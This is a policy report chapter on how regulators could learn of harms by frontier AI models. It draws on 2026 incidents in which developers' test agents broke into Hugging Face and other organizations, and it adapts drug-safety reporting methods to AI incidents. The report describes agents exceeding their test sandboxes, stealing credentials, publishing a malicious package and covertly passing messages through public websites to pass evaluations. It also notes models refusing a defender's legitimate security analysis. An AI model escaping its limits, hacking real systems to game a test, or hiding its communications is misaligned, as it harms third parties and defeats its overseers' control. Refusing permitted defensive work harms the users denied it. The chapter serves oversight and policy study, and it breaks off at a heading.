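A victim of a break-in has login records, network addresses and traces of the commands the intruder ran. Models use the same tools as human hackers, so they leave similar traces. An attacker that recovers from each failure within seconds, in many places at once, is probably an AI agent. Its commands don't identify the model, though, because many agent programs can run on any of a dozen models. The victim also can't see the instructions the agent was given, so it can't tell whether a criminal was using the agent or a test went wrong.

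Many victims never get that far, because they don't notice the intrusion. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the organizations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 first learned of them from someone else. The attacker told them in 14% of all cases, usually with a ransom note, and an outsider such as the police or a security company told them in 43%. The typical intruder had been inside for 10 days when the victim found it and 26 days when an outsider did. These figures cover organizations that could afford Mandiant, so the average victim probably does worse. Victims of a model that breaks in during a test also won't have a ransom note to alert them.

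Victims who know about an attack often don't report it. The FBI secretly spent about seven months inside the systems of the Hive ransomware gang, so it could compare the gang's list of victims with the reports it had received. In January 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

If models under test broke into 100 companies, 43% of the companies noticed, and 20% of those told the police, the police would hear of about 9 break-ins. If a quarter of those 9 companies recognized that an AI was responsible, the government would learn of about two AI break-ins. The quarter is a guess, and the other two rates come from attacks by people, but the true number is probably small.

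Victims also have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI. A company that left a password exposed would rather blame an unprecedented AI attack than its own carelessness. Officials should ask for technical evidence before they accept that a model was involved. Even when one was, the victim may be wrong about what kind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an exception at almost every step. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which already used language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on July 16, describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." The company's own agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where people would have needed days. They reconstructed the timeline and listed the passwords and keys that the attacker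 had touched. By the time it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had closed the holes, shut the attacker out and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. It considered two possibilities, a jailbroken model hosted by some company or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) running without restrictions. The attackers were in fact OpenAI's own agents, which the company was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They had broken in to find material that would help them pass the test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

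The mistake matters for policy because an official who relied on Hugging Face's account on July 16 would have looked for criminals or for ways to restrict open-weight models, and neither would have led to a test inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's report, read beside Hugging Face's, gives the order of events on both sides:

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team sees an agent reach the internet against the rules | |
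| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue | |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, shut it down, and restart hacking tests two days later | |
| July 11–13 | The attack goes unnoticed | Agents break into production systems |
| July 16 | | Announces the break-in, which it found earlier that week and has reported to law enforcement |
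| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| July 19 | New alerts reveal suspicious activity on its own systems | |
| July 20 | Makes the link, tells Hugging Face and begins containment | Confirms that the evidence matches |
| July 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool had detected something inside the research systems searching for machines that would accept a connection. Responders traced the search to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were passing messages through an internal server. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI therefore saw the danger but did not recognize it, and recognition is the second of the five steps from danger to action. Even after staff discovered on July 5 that agents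 had taken over the server, incident response leaders did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Stopping one run in June might not have prevented the July attack, since the company interrupted its hacking tests in early July and the agents found another way out.

Hugging Face, the victim, had contacted law enforcement by July 16 at the latest, at least four days before OpenAI, the developer, discovered its connection to the breach on July 20. The early report doesn't seem to have helped investigators find the source. Hugging Face did not name the agencies it had told. Reuters reported that one was the FBI, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when the FBI had heard, and the FBI declined to comment. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging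 Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent.

The two companies worked out what had happened by sharing evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on another company's storage service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence pointing to the other, but the match became clear only when they talked. An agency that received the victim's evidence and asked the few frontier developers to search their logs for it might have found the match sooner.

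OpenAI would probably have discovered the break-in without Hugging Face's announcement, since alerts on its own systems led it to the stolen credentials. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have told the public within a day. With the break-in already in the news and known to law enforcement, staying silent would have been very risky. METR and Redwood Research began investigating only after that.

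Hugging Face also asked commercial frontier models to analyze the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and told the providers about the problem. This is useful to officials who want stricter safeguards, and most customers would have told only their supplier.

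### Who noticed the other break-ins

One victim's discovery led to the discovery of several others. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. In the worst one, the model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

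In another of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's automatic defenses removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it. PyPI detected the harm, but it would have had no reason to think that the package came from an AI developer's test.

Anthropic's own first search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

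| Model's developer | When the break-in happened | Who noticed first | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | The victim | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| Google, three companies | May | Someone who told Google at the end of July | September |
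| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | August 6 |

Google did not think it had to disclose the break-ins, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). They happened while an AI-security firm was testing Gemini, which may explain why Google did not find them itself. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in tests by Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's tests, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures about its tests to one faulty scenario and explains that the firm waited to publish until every customer involved had commented. Irregular describes this as respect for its customers' own processes, but it knew about several developers' problems, and its silence left the public, and perhaps governments, without a full account for weeks.

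The absence of reports from victims is very weak evidence that a model has done no harm. Of the victims whose accounts are public, only Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own, and few companies have its expertise in AI. Developers hold the best evidence, but they found most of these cases only after another company's embarrassment prompted them to search.

Finding the cause takes even longer. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer study, it revised this explanation, concluding that the models had ignored or misread evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic needed two attempts even with full transcripts and access to the models, so a victim can't be expected to diagnose the cause.

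### Effects too small to report

Some of the harm in 2026 looked like a nuisance. In May, agents that outside researchers believe were OpenAI's began posting on a little-used German wiki for software developers. According to Willison's timeline, a volunteer moderator noticed on June 2 and deleted the posts as spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, using the site as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. The moderator had responded sensibly to what looked like spam, which people don't normally report to a government.

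Outsiders worked out the cause in September by looking across many websites. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, used an AI agent to search the web for odd names and phrases that the agents reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers found likely activity by the agents on at least 14 sites. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters judged the behavior closer to spam than to hacking but wrote that OpenAI had kept it quiet for months. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. That inference is plausible but rests on traces the agents left on public pages.

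On September 25, OpenAI announced that its agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said they had read only public information and had not compromised anything. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a crude hack of the Education Department's civil rights website. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of any impact. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, though it could not attribute all of it to OpenAI.

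These agencies had the relevant traffic on their own servers, but there is no public sign that any of them had recognized that it came from a developer's agents before OpenAI and Transluce reported it. A single website receives a few strange requests among millions, and only someone who compares many sites or has the agents' logs can see that the requests are connected.

### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud

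A 2023 case shows how much depends on the records a customer gets. Hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel of officials and private experts, reconstructed the theft in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

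The State Department's security staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access, using detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license. The alert went off on June 15, 2023, and the department told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft took about ten more days to discover that the intruders were forging login tokens with one of its own secret signing keys. The intruders had gained access by mid-May at the latest. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

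As in the Hugging Face case, the evidence was split. State could see that someone was reading its mail, but only Microsoft could discover the forgery, and when the Board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Unlike Hugging Face, State knew whom to call, because the attack came through a service it was paying for, and it was itself part of the government that needed to know.

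Customers without the expensive logs had little chance of catching the theft. Microsoft later made more of the logs available at no extra cost, under pressure from US officials. Similarly, a customer can usefully report a misbehaving AI agent only if it has a complete record of the agent's actions and knows exactly which version of the model it was using. The developer decides how much of this information to provide, and a government that wants better reports from customers could require developers to provide it.

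### What victims must report

In the United States, the broadest duty will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy, banking and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and is unrelated to CAISI. The law shields companies from lawsuits over their reports, much as banks are shielded from lawsuits over theirs.

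But reporting to CISA is voluntary until a final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026, but in early 2026 it was still planning meetings to hear industry's objections.

Other American rules are narrower. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Hugging Face is privately owned, so this rule did not apply to it. State laws require companies to notify people when an intruder has taken their personal data.

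| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | 4 business days after judging the incident material | The public |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Companies in important sectors | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, one month for a final report | National cybersecurity authorities |
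| EU's data protection regulation | Any organization whose breach puts people's data at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authorities |
| SB 53's public route | Anyone who chooses to | None | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Europe's reporting duties are already wider, and NIS2 requires the final report to cover the probable root cause, which helps only if the victim knows it. None of these rules depends on whether an AI carried out the attack, so an official may receive a proper report of a break-in by a frontier model and file it with thousands of ordinary ones.

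The EU's AI Act also requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system, for instance to screen job applicants, to tell the provider and the authorities if the system causes a serious incident. Lawmakers have moved to postpone this part of the Act from August 2026 to December 2027. For frontier models in general, the Code of Practice asks developers to help users and other outsiders report serious incidents, either to the developer or to the authorities.

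California's SB 53 comes closest to providing a reporting route for this purpose. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so customers, victims and volunteers like those who traced the wiki posts can all file them. Their reports must contain the same four items as a developer's.

Of these items, a victim can usually supply only the date and the short statement of what happened. In mid-July Hugging Face could not have said whether the attack involved a developer's internal use of a model, because it did not know who the developer was. It also could not have explained why the incident qualified. The only one of the law's four categories that does not require actual harm concerns a model that deceives its own developer, which an outsider cannot see. Under the law, the office must review reports from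 developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Unreviewed reports from the public would not appear in it, so a low count could mean that few people reported or that the office reviewed few of their reports. The office could fix much of this without a new law by inviting victims to send network addresses, stolen credentials and account names, even when they can't name a model, and then asking the developers to search for those details.

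## How to read large numbers of user reports: methods from drug safety

Officials can investigate a break-in like the one at Hugging Face individually, but they can't do that for thousands of small complaints, any of which might come from a dangerous model or a careless user. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal rare side effects. *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance* (Kim) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and 32% later needed a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. Tests of AI models before release have the same weakness, since testers try only a small part of what customers will do.

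### How a side effect reaches the regulator

A patient or doctor who suspects a drug caused harm can tell the FDA directly or tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. About 95% of reports come through manufacturers. Manufacturers have 15 days to forward a report of a reaction that is serious and unexpected. They send most other reports in batches, every three months for a new drug's first three years on the market and then once a year. By the end of 2020 the FDA had received 21.4 million reports, 2.2 million of them that year.

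The government hears about most side effects from the drug's maker, which has the most to lose and may hold things back. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, is a well-known example. The FDA said the company had never told it about nine studies of the drug and had left 11 more out of required annual reports, according to Drug Store News' *GSK counters FDA claim of withheld Avandia safety information*. The company replied that the missing information raised no new safety concerns. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to three criminal charges, including one for withholding safety information about Avandia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA weighs lifting restrictions on Glaxo's Avandia* (2013).

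The FDA can use the smaller number of reports it receives directly to check the larger number it receives through manufacturers. If doctors tell the agency about many deaths from a drug and its manufacturer forwards few, the agency knows to question the manufacturer. AI regulators have no working version of either reporting route. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents but not to forward their customers' complaints.

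### Reports that nobody sends

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. The median share missing from the official systems was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The median was lower, but still 85%, in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

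Losing 94% of events is less disastrous than it sounds, because a dangerous drug usually harms more than one person and the regulator needs only some of them to report. The table gives the chance that at least one report arrives, if each harmed person decides independently:

| Harmful events | 2% of events reported | 6% reported | 18% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% | 86% |
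| 50 | 64% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

A fault that affects hundreds of an AI model's customers will probably produce some reports even if very few of them report it, but a fault that has caused two or three break-ins will probably produce none.

Under-reporting does more damage when officials compare products. Reporting runs from 2% to 18% in Hazell and Shakir's range, so one drug could collect nine times as many reports as another that does equal harm. Officials also can't multiply a count by 17 to make up for the missing 94%. In slides on its reporting system, the FDA says that some studies put the reported share at 1% to 10%, but that the true figure is unknown and varies between drugs and over time, so the agency does not assume one. Nobody has measured what share of the harms from AI models is reported.

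### Reports that publicity brings in

In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled the results of earlier trials and found that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. Reports of heart attacks among its users then surged, although doctors were prescribing it less. Pharmacy data show that the number of patients taking it in Canada fell by 26% between May and October (Rawson and Ross Terres, 2013, *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*). Drug safety specialists use the term "stimulated reporting" for a rise in reports caused by publicity or a warning rather than by more harm.

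Reports stimulated by publicity may still be true. A patient who had a heart attack in 2005 may read the news in 2007 and suspect the drug for the first time. Publicity raises the share of events that people report, so the counts before and after it are hard to compare.

*Cardiovascular, ocular and bone adverse reactions associated with thiazolidinediones* (2012), an analysis of FDA reports on rosiglitazone's class of drugs, found that heart attacks were already being reported disproportionately often in the first three months of 2005, before the news. An official who looked only at the later surge could have dismissed the whole signal as an effect of publicity. Without taking publicity into account, the official would have thought that the drug had suddenly become more dangerous.

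Checking a signal month by month can help distinguish a real danger from an effect of publicity. In *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017) found that the link between rosiglitazone and heart attacks was statistically significant in nearly every period. The link between a related drug, pioglitazone, and heart failure was significant in only a few scattered months, and they concluded that it was probably an artefact of publicity about rosiglitazone. That conclusion was almost certainly wrong. Clinical trials have shown that pioglitazone can cause heart failure, and its American label has carried the FDA's most prominent kind of warning about this since 2007. A signal that comes and goes with news coverage deserves suspicion, but it can still reflect a real danger.

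Another check is to look at who sends the reports. Maciejewski and colleagues found that health professionals submitted half of the reports, patients over a third and lawyers 3%. The mix can shift quickly for a single drug. After a November 2000 study linked the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to heart problems, reports from physicians stayed level while reports from lawyers grew substantially. The lawyers' clients may well have had heart attacks, but a law firm looking for plaintiffs has different reasons to report than a doctor who noticed something odd.

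Publicity doesn't always increase reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had received FDA alerts. For 43 of them, it could also measure the change in reports after a "sham alert," an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones, so the alerts made no visible difference on average. Four of the five researchers worked for a company that sold analysis of this data, which gave them a reason to want the data to be reliable. The study also compared the quarters before and after the one containing the alert, so it could have missed a burst that faded within weeks. Still, the result is a good reason not to attribute every rise in reports to publicity.

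But most FDA alerts get little attention outside medicine. The break-in at Hugging Face was on front pages for weeks, so AI regulators should expect something closer to what happened with rosiglitazone and rofecoxib.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Since regulators don't know how many people a drug has harmed, they often compare reports with other reports. The simplest tool is the proportional reporting ratio:

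PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

For an AI model, the four letters are counts of reports:

- a: reports on this model that concern the harm in question
- b: reports on this model that concern anything else
- c: reports on all other models that concern the same harm
- d: reports on all other models that concern anything else

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of one model's reports that describe a particular harm with the share for other models. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports on one model, and 40 of them describe the model getting into outside systems without being asked. Of 10,000 reports on other models, 100 describe the same thing. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the PRR is 4. This case meets a common rule of thumb for review, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and a statistical test that makes chance an unlikely explanation.

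Now suppose the news changes what people report, while every model goes on behaving exactly as before:

| What happens | This model: harm / all reports | Other models: harm / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 / 1,000 | 100 / 10,000 | 4.0 |
| News about this model triples its 40 reports | 120 / 1,080 | 100 / 10,000 | 11.1 |
| An outage brings 1,000 complaints about this model | 40 / 2,000 | 100 / 10,000 | 2.0 |
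| News about a rival adds 300 reports of break-ins by it | 40 / 1,000 | 400 / 10,300 | 1.0 |

The last row is the most worrying for a regulator. A scandal over one developer's model can keep the same fault in another developer's model from showing up in the statistics, so analysts should repeat the calculation without the first model.

The FDA uses such ratios to find questions, and Kim describes the method as generating hypotheses, not proving causation. When a ratio looks high, the agency's reviewers read the individual reports. The FDA also uses a more elaborate version that moves ratios based on only a few reports closer to 1, since a single odd report can otherwise produce a high ratio.

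Two practical problems would carry over to AI. The first is that the same product can appear under many names. Reports on the antidepressant fluoxetine, best known as Prozac, use 378 different names for it. When Maciejewski and colleagues searched for "Prozac," they found only four reports of sexual dysfunction, a well-known side effect, and the association was not significant. When they combined all the names, they found 87 reports, and the association was highly significant. AI models have the same problem. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, cloud companies resell it, and other companies build it into products whose users may never learn which model they are using. A regulator would need a list linking each product to its model and version, and only developers and their customers could supply it.

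The second problem is that people use different products for different things. Many reports list death as a side effect of thalidomide in patients who took it for a bone marrow cancer that is itself often fatal. Similarly, a model popular with security companies will collect reports about hacking because its customers use it for that. The 2012 analysis of rosiglitazone dealt with this by comparing the drug only with other diabetes drugs. Officials should likewise compare coding agents with coding agents, and leave out chatbots that can't reach an outside system.

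### From reports to a rate of harm

A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that a model breaks into systems four times as often as others. It would be 4 whether the model had handled a million tasks or a billion, because usage doesn't appear in the formula. To estimate a rate of harm, an official needs two more numbers:

harm per task = reports ÷ (share of events reported × number of tasks)

If people report 6% of break-ins, the 40 reports represent about 667 break-ins. That would be an alarming rate of one in 1,500 if the model had done a million tasks, but one in 75,000 if it had done 50 million. The 6% is a guess, and an estimate based on 2% would be nine times as high as one based on 18%. The number of tasks can be counted, but the data are in the billing records of the developer and the hosts that resell the model.

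Drug researchers can buy data on how many people take a drug. Rawson and Ross Terres combined 1,037 reports from GlaxoSmithKline's own database with commercial data covering 63% of Canadian prescriptions. The average monthly rate of reported heart problems was 2.3 per 100,000 patients before November 2007 and 2.2 afterward. By the end of 2010, the number of patients had fallen 70% from its peak, so anyone counting only reports would have seen fewer of them and might have thought the drug had become safer. Both researchers worked for GlaxoSmithKline, and their margins of error were wide because there were so few reports. Even so, nobody outside an AI developer could do the same calculation for a model.

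*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index in which the major developers scored 15% on average for openness about their models' effects after release, the worst area the index measured. The report suggests that companies hosting models could publish periodic figures on the models' use. A regulator would need more detailed figures than a count of users. To calculate a rate of break-ins, for example, it would need the number of tasks a model carried out as an agent with internet access. A developer that chose its own measure could make any rate look small by including every casual chat in the total.

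### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

Reports work best for unusual harms. A heart attack isn't unusual in an elderly arthritis patient, so few doctors would have thought to blame the painkiller rofecoxib. Researchers found the scale of the problem by searching medical records.

In a 2005 study in The Lancet, David Graham of the FDA and his co-authors used the records of nearly 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. They identified 8,143 people who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, matched them with about 31,000 similar members who had not, and compared which painkillers the two groups had been taking. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug, and about three and a half times as high at doses above 25 milligrams a day. The researchers estimated that rofecoxib had caused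 between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004, after its own trial.

This study counted patients whether or not anyone suspected the drug, so under-reporting and publicity had little effect on it. The records also covered people who took a drug and stayed healthy, so they supplied the usage figures that reports lack.

Searching records can also correct the reports. In 2010 Graham and colleagues analyzed the insurance records of 227,571 older patients who took rosiglitazone or pioglitazone, a study covered in Scientific American's *Evidence mounts against diabetes drug*. Patients on rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths than those on pioglitazone, but no clear excess of heart attacks, the harm that had dominated the reports. A large trial had also found no increase in heart attacks, though too few occurred to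 rule out a modest increase. Rosiglitazone did deserve a closer look, but the reports may have pointed to the wrong harm. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013.

After the Vioxx affair, Congress told the FDA to build a permanent system for such searches. The system, Sentinel, started as a pilot in 2009 and went into full operation in 2016. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records but store them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same program, and each runs it on its own machines and returns only summary results. The system covers well over 100 million people.

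A similar arrangement would suit AI well, because developers and hosts don't want to hand over customers' conversations. A regulator could write a search for agents that used credentials nobody had given them, send it to every frontier developer, and get back the number of matches and the number of tasks searched. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts in 2026 shows that searches on this scale are practical. But developers would be searching for evidence against themselves, whereas insurers have little to lose by finding a dangerous drug. The regulator would therefore have to check the searches, for example by planting a few known cases in the logs and seeing whether the developer reported them. The searches would also miss models that customers run on their own machines.

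### What AI incident databases can support

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of AI incidents. A nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs it. Volunteers submit articles, mostly from the news, and editors decide which describe a new incident. Its numbering had passed 1,200 by November 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, up 56% from 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles around the world and has thousands of entries.

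Both depend on journalists, so stimulated reporting is built into their counts. The 56% rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it, and the database offers no way to tell which. It is also too small for ratios, because sorting 1,200 incidents by 50 models and 20 kinds of harm would leave an average of about one incident per combination. Many entries concern deepfakes, self-driving cars or older software, and news articles often don't say which model was involved.

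Such a collection can still show that something has happened at least once, which is enough to refute a developer's claim that it's impossible. Officials can also use it to decide what to search for in the logs. They shouldn't use it to decide which developer's models are safest, because the most famous company will usually have the most entries.

Official channels receive even fewer reports. The public doesn't yet know how many incident reports California has received, because the state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. The European AI Office receives its incident reports in confidence. These channels collect reports of rare, serious events, and officials should read each one. Calculating the ratio requires thousands of ordinary complaints, which go to developers' support desks.

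A government using the drug regulators' methods could therefore adopt their rule too, and make developers forward complaints about a short list of dangerous behaviors every three months, along with usage figures for each model. Keeping the list short would limit the defensive over-reporting seen in banking. A common form would also help, because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union will otherwise each hold only part of the data. The FDA had separate databases for drugs, vaccines and animal medicines, and in March 2026 it began merging them into one, as CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reports.

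The form should ask for enough detail to test the complaint. Kim contrasts two reports of the same blood disorder. One records only that a man took a drug and fell ill on an unknown date. The other records normal blood tests on the day he started the drug, a collapse in his platelet count 14 days later, and a full recovery five days after he stopped. The second is far better evidence that the drug caused the illness, because he fell ill after starting it and recovered after stopping.

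For an AI model, the equivalent details are the exact version, the instructions, the permissions, the log, and whether the behavior stopped when the customer switched models. Doctors rarely risk giving a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns. But an official can rerun an AI agent a hundred times in an isolated copy of the same system, if the developer still has the version that misbehaved and will make it available. METR's investigators could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

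## Insiders at AI companies

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer. Some staff have daily access to the developer's internal logs, which would settle many complaints about a model. Apart from the few outside testers a company admits, only insiders can warn a government about a model before its release, and they usually risk more by speaking than any other source.

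### What only insiders see

Insiders work with models that nobody else can try. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer or reseller would have discovered how it behaved.

Insiders also know which warnings their managers have set aside. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29, 2026. The lawmakers cited a New York Times story that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter from Casar, dated August 31, did not mention these warnings.

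If the account is accurate, the employees' warning was specific and correct. OpenAI has since run its new monitors on a replay of the attack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees, though a monitor that catches an attack is easier to build after studying the attack. The public heard the story third-hand, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar warnings came to nothing.

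Even a government with legal powers may struggle to learn what ordinary staff know. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If these claims are true, an employee on the right team could have told the state about the incidents months earlier, without a subpoena. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that the public currently hears about a lab's safety incidents only when the lab chooses to disclose them.

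Insiders can miss dangers too. An engineer who trains models may know little about the safeguards, and companies limit access to their most sensitive projects. Insiders can also misread what they see, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the hacking test continue. Still, of the five steps from danger to action, insiders probably fail most often at deciding to report.

### The legal routes

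California's SB 53 contains the main American protection written for AI staff. It forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly figures on the reports received.

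Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors, advisers and most engineers. Jacob Coxon, who gave the most widely read warning by any AI insider when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, might not have qualified because his job was training models. California's general labor law protects every employee, but only for reporting suspected violations of law.

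The European Union's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials reply through a secure inbox. People who used it had little legal protection until August 2, 2026, when the EU's whistleblower directive began to cover reports of AI Act violations. The directive protects current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and suppliers' employees. It also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it. However, most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, and someone dismissed there would probably find it hard to use the European protections.

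Securities law gives insiders another way to report. A developer may have misled investors if it tells them it closely monitors its models when its managers know that it doesn't. Anyone can report that to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards and forbids companies to obstruct such reports.

| Route | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
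| SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| California labor law | All employees | Suspected violations of law | In force |
| EU directive and AI Office tool | Staff, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Violations of the AI Act | Tool open since November 2025; protection since August 2026 |
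| SEC program | Employees who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | Open since 2011, with rewards |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | Bill in Congress |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would be the first federal law written for AI insiders. It would let them report to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and give those who suffer retaliation their jobs back with double back pay. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The Great American AI Act, a broader federal proposal, has circulated as a draft but is not yet law. Whistleblower groups worry that a broad federal law could override state AI laws, including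 SB 53's protections. In December 2025, a coalition of these groups published a letter supporting Grassley's bill and opposing any such override.

### Dangers that break no law

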